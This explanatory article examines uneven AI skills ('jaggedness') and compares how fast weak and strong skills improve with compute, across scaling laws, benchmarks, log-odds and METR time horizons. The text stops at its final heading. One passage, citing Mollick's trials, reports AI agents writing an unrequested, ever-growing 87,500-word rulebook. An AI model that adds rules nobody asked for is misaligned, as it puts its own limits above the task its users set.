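# Scaling slopes of weak AI skills compared with strong ones

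## What does it mean to compare how fast weak and strong AI skills improve?

AI language models do some kinds of work far better than others, and which kinds they do best often has little to do with how hard people find the same work. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term to a 2023 paper that the management scholar Ethan Mollick co-wrote, which described a "jagged technological frontier", and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed profiles and metrics for describing how jagged a model is. Such a profile describes one model at one moment, while scaling slopes describe how fast a model's worst skills improve compared with its best ones as developers use more computing power.

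*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how uneven AI skills were in late 2026. Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, and asked whether it was artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can match most human experts in most kinds of thinking work done on a computer. Mollick's answer was "almost". From a single prompt, the model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try. When told to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and wrote a plan that would have impressed Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, if it had come from a team of MBA students.

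The gaps were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously heavy literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Cross-checks found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model found none of these faults itself, though it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick had pointed it out. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”,Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same post, describes another case. A team of AI agents (copies of the model, each working on part of a job) had built 328 virtual 3D worlds, and Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents began a rulebook that nobody had requested, adding a rule for every new problem and deleting none. Within twelve days it had 204 sections and about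 87,500 words.

These are one experienced user's trials, mostly single runs, and they show where the model was weak but not how fast it was improving. In April 2025, Mollick judged the leading models superhuman in some areas and so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to know which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he thought the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", so the weak spots seem to have moved. Two impressions can't settle whether taste and judgement themselves improved over those nineteen months, or how their progress compares with that of coding. Answering those questions would require measuring both the skill and what went into the model.

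### Compute, size and benchmarks

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out, and training compute is the number used to make a model. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, a program shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model's size is its number of parameters. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text needs roughly 10²² operations. Frontier models need far more, though perhaps less than outsiders assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including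 later training stages.

The most important of those later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. A model can use more of it by writing out longer reasoning before it answers, which has helped most on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

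Researchers measure an AI skill with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The score is always a proxy for the skill. For example, a benchmark for reading charts also tests arithmetic and instruction following, so a low score does not by itself show which of the three skills was weak.

### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, developers track the model's loss, a measure of prediction error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, calls progress on this one quantity key to understanding the advance of AI. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models grow. The usual form, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as still the basis for work on pretraining, is:

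L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the error that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data from trained models. If α is 0.3, for example, making a model ten times larger halves the middle term, and another tenfold increase halves it again. Each increase reduces the error by a smaller amount than the one before, but the curve is smooth, and developers can extend it to models they have not yet built.

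However, the curve describes an average over kinds of text, L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + …, where p is each kind's share of the data and ℓ is the model's loss on it. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 1, L falls by only 0.001. By comparison, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 0.08. You couldn't tell from a change of that size whether the one-in-a-thousand skill had improved, stalled or got worse.

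There is also some evidence that models learn rare skills differently from common ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained small networks on a mixture of 32 simple prediction tasks, some common and some rare. A network with limited capacity keeps the features that reduce total error most, so a feature's rank depends on how often its task comes up multiplied by how much the feature explains when it does. Common tasks fill the capacity first. Total error fell predictably as the networks widened, but only wider networks learned the rare tasks. Likewise, when they added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex ones. Those models are tiny by current standards, but the results show that total error can fall smoothly while a rare skill doesn't improve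 for a long while.

Going from loss to a benchmark score weakens the link further. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that the score followed a simple, predictable curve as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. The other 28 did not all fail to improve. They include tasks with noisy gains and tasks with sudden large ones, as well as tasks with no trend or a decline. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that loss does correspond to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes earlier findings that compute predicts a model's aggregate score across many tasks even where single tasks are noisy. OpenAI scientist Pachocki seems to accept that individual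 skills are often hard to forecast even when the average is predictable. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects transformative new capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan pointed out on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. If loss can fail to reflect differences that large in overall ability, it is a poor guide to any one weak skill, so each weak skill needs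 its own curve.

### Slopes and their four patterns

A skill's slope is the change in its measured performance for each tenfold increase in compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% on a benchmark, and a similar model trained with 10²⁶ scores 52%, the score rose 12 points over two tenfold increases, so the slope is 6 points per tenfold increase.

Companies often keep their compute figures private, in which case researchers measure the change per year or per model generation instead. These slopes are easier to get but harder to interpret, because better data, better training methods and more compute all affect them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The change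 in slope is real, but how much of it came from compute can't be determined from the dates alone. Comparisons between individual models have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, observes that Fable 5.2's gains over Anthropic's smaller Opus 5.5 were large on some benchmarks and minimal on others, and that Opus stayed ahead on a couple.

A weak skill can follow any of four patterns as compute grows. The scores below are invented percentages and include a strong skill for comparison.

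| Training compute (operations) | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong skill | 45 | 57 | 69 | 80 | 90 |
| Weak skill, slow but positive | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| Weak skill, flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak skill, inverse | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| Weak skill, jump | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 65 |

The slow skill gains 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, about a quarter of the strong skill's rate. The flat skill doesn't change with compute over this range. With inverse scaling, larger models do worse. The last skill's score stays the same for three tenfold increases and then rises 44 points in the next.

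Without the right-hand column, the flat skill and the jumping skill differ by a single point, and no analysis of the remaining scores could tell them apart. An inverse skill poses a similar problem because some declines reverse at larger scale, giving a U-shaped curve, and the first half of that curve looks like any other decline.

A slow skill is also easy to mistake for a flat one because benchmark scores are noisy. On a benchmark of 100 questions, luck typically shifts a score near 20% by about 4 points, which is more than the slow skill gains from a tenfold increase in compute. Comparing two neighbouring columns therefore can't reliably show whether the skill is slow or flat. A benchmark of 2,500 questions cuts the typical error to 0.8 points, and a wider range of compute lets a small slope produce a larger total gain. Lourie and colleagues found that range made a difference on BoolQ,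 a set of yes-or-no reading questions. One group of models showed no trend, but the trend was much clearer in a second group that covered a wider range of loss. They also found that CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another, though the studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. A claim that a skill is flat therefore means little without the range of compute, the size of the benchmark and the format of the questions.

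### Weak compared with what?

"Weak" can mean that a model does worse than people, or that it does worse than it does elsewhere. A skill is often weak in one sense but not the other. If a model scores 95% on physics problems and 75% on legal ones, law is its weaker skill, but it is still better than practising lawyers if they score 60% on the same legal problems. A model's stronger skills can also be worse than people's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. They included the top two models on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The weak skills that matter most here, like the taste and judgement in Mollick's tests, are weak in both senses.

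It follows that "catching up" has two meanings, and they ask different things of a slope. One is to reach the human bar, the score that people get on the same task. Since that mark stays put, any positive slope gets there eventually, unless progress levels off first. The other is parity with the model's own strong skills, which are moving too. Suppose a weak skill starts at 30% and gains 5 points per tenfold, a strong skill starts at 50% and gains 10, and people score 50% on the weak skill's test. After four tenfold increases the weak skill has reached the human bar, while its distance from the strong skill has doubled, from 20 points to 40. (Percentages stop at 100, so the strong skill must soon slow down on paper whatever happens underneath. This is one reason why some researchers prefer other scales, such as log-odds or the length of task a model can finish.)

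Mollick called the present stage a "phase" and wondered "a bit anxiously, how long it will last", a line that *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes. On the transient view, the phase will pass as AI development continues and today's weak skills catch up. On the lasting view, some skills will stay weak however far developers scale present methods. Someone could consistently hold the transient view about the human bar and the lasting view about parity. In the invented case above, both views would be right for as long as the two slopes held.

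## What do the transient and lasting views predict?

### The case that weak skills will catch up

The best-known picture of the transient view is a sketch by the writer Tomas Pueyo. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* (Romero, 2025) describes it as a blue circle representing human ability, with a small, irregular blob inside representing AI. From frame to frame, the blob grows past the circle in a few directions, then covers nearly all of it, and finally spreads far beyond it.

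In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) explains the reasoning behind the sketch before disagreeing with it. On this view, people's collective ability is mostly fixed, while AI ability is growing fast. Running a vending machine could remain one of AI's weaker skills, for example, and AI could still end up doing it better than any person. A weak skill can keep lagging behind the model's other skills, because the only comparison that matters is with human ability.

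The outcome then depends on whether the growth reaches the weak skills. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues from recent history that it will. In 2021 AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic, and it could write only short snippets of code that people had to check. By August 2026 it was writing code on its own and answering century-old conjectures. Extrapolating from that record suggests that "AI will soon learn to do the things it's currently bad at". The post concedes that the order in which AI gains skills is hard to predict, and its forecast that AGI will arrive before long assumes that developers neither hit a natural limit nor choose to stop.

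The weakness of this argument is that it lists coding and mathematics because they improved, so it can't show how many other skills didn't. It is fairer to pick a skill while it is still weak and then track it. SimpleBench, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, comes close to that. One question is how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that advanced high-school students get about 75%, while models like OpenAI's o1 got about half of that even though they could do graduate-level mathematics. By March 2026 the first models were roughly at the human level. The same post warns that much of the progress on such limitations comes from more parameters, longer reasoning and repeated attempts, which may be too expensive for agents that run all day.

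Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the weak skill also gained on the strong one in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, the Google DeepMind proposal for measuring jaggedness. They express each score as the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics rose from 1.99 to 2.29, while visual reasoning rose from −1.02 to 0.47, passing the human average. But they picked the two benchmarks to illustrate a method, and the mathematics test left little room for improvement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15, and a perfect score would have been only 2.50 on their scale.

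Some holders of the transient view expect weak skills to start improving faster. They argue that once AI can automate AI research, it can do whatever research would fix its own weaknesses, as Helen Toner, of the Georgetown policy research center CSET, describes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (Toner, 2025). I think this is the transient view's best mechanism, but it is hard to test, because no shallow slope measured today would refute it. Toner calls a chart by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner the "epitome" of the view. The chart runs from GPT-2 as a preschooler through GPT-4 as a smart high schooler to an automated AI researcher. Its single axis can't represent a model that performs like a professor at one task and a preschooler at another.

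Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, concedes more to the other side, accepting that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing and that its worst performance is still well below human level. But Coey argues that when a very jagged model matches people at its worst skill, it will already be far beyond them on average, so anyone who judges AI by its worst skill will notice its progress late. Coey also doubts that scientific taste and judgement are special, because evolution selected for them in people as it plausibly did for face recognition and language, where AI has already caught up. That is a reason to expect progress on taste, but it doesn't show how fast it will be.

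### The case that unevenness will last

The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew Pueyo's blob as a spiky star. In Romero's account, the spikes get longer as models scale, but the valleys between them stay deep. Romero writes, "It's trivial to raise the ceiling of capabilities but hard to raise the floor." Fraser then redrew the human circle as a star too, because people also have odd strengths and weaknesses and look well-rounded only on tests of what people do. Two stars with different shapes can both grow without either ever covering the other.

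Mollick's reply to Pueyo starts from the same picture, in which AI may become superhuman in many areas but never fully overlap with human work, for example because models lack lasting memory of what they learn on the job. The reply then looks at whole jobs, where even a small weakness can be a bottleneck. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical research) in two days instead of about twelve work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. It couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but the process still needed a person. Some bottlenecks also lie outside AI's skills. A drug trial has to recruit patients and wait, however good the model that proposed the drug.

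Mollick concedes that a bottleneck can vanish quickly. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system, and AI companies focus on such problems. For instance, once Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw legible, accurate images, AI could make slides as pictures and no longer had to build them in code. In a talk published by Sana Labs, Mollick adds that counting the letters in "strawberry" and solving olympiad mathematics both stopped being weak spots within a year, when reasoning models arrived.

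So Mollick expects sudden gains in particular skills and continued unevenness overall, because "every lurch forward leaves yet more edges in which humans are needed". What has happened since fits both expectations. Hallucinations were one of the bottlenecks in the 2025 essay, but taste and judgement had replaced them by the time Mollick tested Fable 5.2.

Toner offers four reasons for unevenness to continue:

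- Developers can check some work automatically, and reinforcement learning then improves it very fast. Nobody has a good automatic score for a business strategy, or for fitting two children's summer camps around their friends' plans.
- A codebase is text that anyone can paste into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages the center's finances has to know which portals misbehave, which guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception.
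- Some users have opponents. A scientist's research assistant works among friends, while a military system or a public-facing agent meets people who are trying to make it fail.
- Some work is physical, or depends on physical experience. Toner doubts that a model without decades of tinkering in a lab could match a senior chemist's advice, even over a video call.

Only the first is mainly about how much a model learns from each unit of compute. In the second and fourth, the model lacks information, and more compute won't help much until someone supplies that information. The third undermines the idea of a fixed human bar, because attackers improve too.

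Lee (2026) develops the first reason in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The robotics startup Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking practice in a few hours, and its real robot then walked without any changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate, because if the modelled forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Lee argues that code and mathematics are easy to simulate, like walking, while most professional work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well. For that work, companies must collect data from human demonstrations or live trial and error, which is slower and more expensive. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

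None of these writers names a skill that AI can never learn. Lee's argument is about speed and cost. Toner says that for many of the weak areas "probably the curve is going up", and that continued jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually beating people at most or all things. Toner focuses on the order in which skills arrive and the time between them. Romero considers the stronger claim that a star can never cover a circle, but rejects it as incomplete and allows that the AI star could grow fast enough to cover the human one. These writers therefore disagree with the transient view mostly about how quickly weak skills improve, and only occasionally about whether there is a limit to that improvement.

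### The two views as lines

Suppose that a skill improves in a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% is zero, 30% is −0.85 and 95% is 2.94. The constant a sets the skill's level, and b is its slope, now measured in log-odds. (Other scales are possible, and the choice can change which of two skills seems to be improving faster.)

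To reach the human bar, a weak skill needs:

tenfolds = (human bar − weak skill now) / b

Any positive b gives a finite answer, which is Pueyo's argument in one line. Parity with a strong skill is a harder test:

tenfolds = (strong skill now − weak skill now) / (b of weak skill − b of strong skill)

The weak skill catches up with the strong one only if it has the larger slope. If the slopes are equal, the gap stays the same, and if the weak skill has the smaller slope, the gap keeps growing.

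Take a weak skill at 30% on a test where people score 95%. The distance is 2.94 + 0.85 = 3.79. At a slope of 0.5 the skill needs 7.6 tenfold increases in compute, and at 1.5 it needs 2.5. Now add a strong skill that starts at 60% and gains 1.5 per tenfold while the weak one gains 0.5:

| Tenfold increases in compute | Weak skill | Strong skill | Weak skill's distance from human bar (log-odds) | Gap between the skills (log-odds) |
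|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 3.79 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 54% | 97% | 2.79 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 76% | 99.8% | 1.79 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 90% | 99.99% | 0.79 | 7.25 |
| 7.6 | 95% | over 99.99% | 0 | 8.84 |

People who hold the transient view can cite the fourth column, where the distance from people falls to zero, while those who hold the lasting view can cite the fifth, where the gap grows sevenfold. Both sides agree on every score in the table. If the two slopes were swapped, the weak skill would catch up with the strong one after only 1.25 tenfold increases, and both measures would support the transient view.

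A skill with a ceiling may never reach 95%, however much compute is added. If a fifth of the questions depend on information the model will never have, for example, its score can't exceed 80%. Such a ceiling is hard to detect while scores are well below it. A capped skill that starts at 30% and initially improves at the same rate as the slow skill in the table reaches 52% after two tenfold increases in compute, against 54% for the uncapped skill. That difference is too small to detect on a typical benchmark. After four tenfold increases, the scores are 68% and 76%, and the capped skill's curve begins to flatten visibly.

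### From tenfolds to years

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 0.7 tenfold increases a year. At that pace, the fast skill would reach the human bar in 3.6 years and the slow one in about 11. Epoch expects its trends to continue through 2030, by which time the fast skill would have reached the bar and the slow one would be at roughly 63%.

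Compute may well grow more slowly. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate with more chips, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Growth would be slower still if compute for the largest training runs grew only as fast as chip sales across the industry. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

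| Growth in training compute | Slope of 1.5 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| 3.6× a year | 4.6 years | 14 years |
| 2.5× a year | 6.4 years | 19 years |

All of these figures assume that the slopes hold and that only training compute changes, and neither assumption is safe. Better algorithms and data would shorten the wait, and reinforcement learning aimed at the weak skill might too. But 7.6 tenfold increases is about 40 million times as much compute, and nobody knows whether anyone will ever be able to afford that. A weak skill may therefore never reach the level its trend line predicts, even if the slope is positive.

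At least one research group has published a forecast with a date that fits the transient view. Using more than 17,000 evaluations by workers of how well AI did tasks from their own jobs, the group predicts that AI could complete most text-based tasks with 80% to 95% success by 2029 if current trends continue, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports. Success here means "minimally sufficient" quality, which is lower than what a good worker produces, so the forecast could come true even if Lee is right about the professions.

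### What would count against each view

Each view makes one claim about people and another about the model's own strong skills, and different results bear on each.

- A weak skill that stays flat while strong skills rise in the same models counts against catching up with people. So does one that levels off below the human bar, or one that gets worse and doesn't recover.
- If most weak skills have smaller slopes than the strong ones, on a scale that researchers chose in advance, the transient view is wrong about parity.
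- The lasting view is wrong about people if the skills its holders named as stubborn reach the human score on new questions, and keep it when the wording changes.
- It is wrong about parity if the gap between weak and strong skills narrows over several model generations, and the strong skills still had room to improve on their tests.

A test of the two views has to fix its list of weak skills beforehand. Otherwise defenders of either view can always pick examples that suit them, whether new gaps for the lasting view or closed ones for the transient view. Choosing the skills with the lowest scores also includes some that scored low by bad luck, and those scores will tend to rise in the next model whatever the true slope. Some skills also don't have a usable human bar yet. When Fable 5.2 made a joyless course website, Mollick couldn't tell whether the cause was a weakness in the model, a difference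 in taste or a poorly specified request.

A flat stretch must last long enough to rule out a slope that would matter. On a benchmark of 100 questions with scores near 30%, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of about 0.6 in log-odds from chance alone. If the two models score the same, they must therefore be at least 1.2 tenfolds apart to exclude a slope of 0.5, which takes a little under two years at the current pace. With 2,500 questions, a quarter of a tenfold is enough. But models also differ in their data and training, so two tenfolds, or about three years, is a more sensible minimum. A slope much smaller than 0.5 could still go undetected, but it would give the transient view little support, because at a slope of 0.1 the human bar is 38 tenfolds away.

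Even a long flat stretch can't rule out a later jump, so anyone who holds the transient view and expects a jump should say in advance what would trigger it and how much compute it should take at most.

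## On what scale can the slopes of different skills be compared?

Whether a weak skill is catching up with a strong one can depend on the scale. If a new model raises a weak skill from 20% to 40% and a strong skill from 90% to 97%, the gap narrows in percentage points, because the weak skill gains 20 points and the strong skill gains 7. In log-odds, the gap widens. The odds, meaning successes per failure, rise from 0.25 to 0.67 for the weak skill and from 9 to 32 for the strong skill. These are increases of 2.7 times and 3.6 times, or log-odds gains of 0.98 and 1.28.

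| Measure | Weak skill (20% to 40%) | Strong skill (90% to 97%) | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +20 | +7 | Weak |
| Number of successes | doubled | up 8% | Weak |
| Log-odds | +0.98 | +1.28 | Strong |
| Number of failures | down 25% | down 70% | Strong |

All the rows are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. If a person has to redo every task the model fails, the new model saves 20 redos per hundred tasks on the weak skill and 7 on the strong one. If a job has ten steps and one failure ruins it, the strong skill's gain matters far more. The chance of finishing the job rises from 35% to 74% with the strong skill, but is still only about one in ten thousand with the weak one.

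### What survives a change of scale

Psychologists have run into this problem too. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops further in the second condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, although researchers would normally conclude that it is, because the theory is about the quality of the stored information and the experiment measures only the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four curves that could link the two, all of which fit the same four data points. With two of the curves, forgetting is faster in the second condition. With the third it is equally fast in both, and with the fourth it is slower in the second.

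Crossovers, where the order of the results flips, are the only differences that remain under every order-preserving change of scale. With two skills and two models, a crossover occurs when one skill overtakes the other or when one rises while the other falls. When both skills rise and neither overtakes the other, as in the example above, stretching one part of the scale can remove or reverse the difference between their gains. Stretching can also make equal gains unequal.

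*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states this as a rule of thumb in its subtitle: the smallest effect in a two-by-two comparison is always uninterpretable. In the example, the two skills differ by 63.5 points on average and the two models by 13.5. The comparable figure for the interaction, half the difference between the gains, is 6.5. The interaction is the smallest effect, so without further assumptions the scores can't support the claim that one skill improved faster.

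Slopes are harder to compare across AI benchmarks, because Loftus assumed that one curve applied to both conditions, whereas each benchmark has its own. Suppose the designer of the weak skill's test doubles its length by adding questions every model gets right. Scores of 20% and 40% become 60% and 70%, so the gain halves although the models are the same. With enough easy questions, the weak skill's scores could even overtake the strong skill's. If each test can have its own scale, the only findings that don't depend on the scale are the direction in which each skill moved and whether the model scored above or below people on the same questions.

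Whether a weak skill has caught up with the human bar doesn't depend on the scale, but whether it has caught up with a strong skill always does. Anyone who claims or denies parity between the two skills therefore has to defend a common scale first. One candidate is Google DeepMind's proposal to count human standard deviations, but the size of that unit depends on how much the people in the comparison group differ from one another.

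### Floors, ceilings and guessing

Log-odds are popular partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Converting the scores to log-odds turns that curve into a straight line, so one number can describe its slope. This works only if the curve runs from 0% to 100%, and many curves start higher or level off lower.

The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, shows both ends of the problem. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. As the newsletter Understanding AI recounts, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which stops honest scores near 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting them. A simple correction measures how far a model has come between the floor and the ceiling:

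adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, the same scores give rather different slopes:

| Step | Percentage points | Log-odds, raw | Log-odds, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 11.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 42.5 | 2.09 | 3.19 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 | 3.8 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The last step is a third as large as the first in percentage points, but four-fifths as large in adjusted log-odds. However, a one-point error in the estimated share of faulty questions would change which step is larger. If the true ceiling were 92%, the last step would be 1.20 in adjusted log-odds, which is larger than the first.

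Floors are more of a problem for weak skills. If the test in the opening example had five options per question, guessing alone would score about 20%. The score adjusted for guessing would rise from zero to 25%, and the gain in log-odds would be undefined because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Progress can also happen entirely below a floor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A flat line at the floor may only mean that the questions are too hard to register the improvement.

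### One ability scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tried to get around these limits by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark from the results themselves. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single formula to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Another way to write the formula is log-odds = α × (C − D), so the log-odds rise by α for each unit of general capability.

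The capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Over a year, a score of 30% would rise to 69% on a benchmark with an α of 3, but only to 43% on one with an α of 1. In this formula, α describes how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's questions is spread. If a test mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, each improvement in the model brings only a few more into reach, and the score rises slowly. If all the questions are about equally hard, the score rises quickly once models reach that level. Two tests of the same skill could therefore have very different values of α, so a low α doesn't necessarily mean that models learn the skill slowly.

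A low α shows that scores on a benchmark respond weakly to general capability, which is useful for forecasting those scores. The cause might be a wide spread of questions, a ceiling that the formula ignores, or a skill that depends on something other than general capability, and α alone can't show which. The absolute size of α is also arbitrary, because doubling every α while halving every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Only the ratios of α between benchmarks are meaningful.

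A deeper limitation for studying jaggedness is that the formula gives each model one capability number, so unevenness can only show up as errors in its predictions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a skill were really falling behind, newer models would fall further and further below their predicted scores. Checking for this pattern is a better test than α, but it is weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where it matters most, because few models have scored well on them and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty.

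### Measuring skill in human working time

A time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of time. The nonprofit METR gives AI models software tasks and measures, or in some cases estimates, how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits this curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours.

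This is an attractive common scale in principle, because hours mean something outside the test and there is no maximum score. But none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and estimates for the best models depend heavily on details of the data. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR instead changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Performance was strictly better, but removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper. METR considers the choice of tasks an even bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

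METR's formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like the same tenfold gain on METR's chart. On tasks held back from the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all twelve measures they used, mostly because it did better for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

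In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, their estimates almost matched METR's original ones. So METR's chart may represent ability well on an arbitrary scale, even where its hours are misleading.

If a weak skill's horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 while a strong skill's grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, a chart of horizons would show equal slopes. If both skills had the conversion curve that Nguyen and Fithian found, the weak skill would have improved much less. But the two skills may not share that curve. Its flat stretch comes from one set of software tasks, and other kinds of work may have flat stretches elsewhere or only a loose link between human time and AI difficulty. METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding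 tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 44.4% of the tasks that people can finish in under half an hour were still hard for AI agents. Before comparing horizons across kinds of work, researchers should check that human time predicts AI success in each kind and that equal steps in time mean equal steps in difficulty.

### One trend, two verdicts

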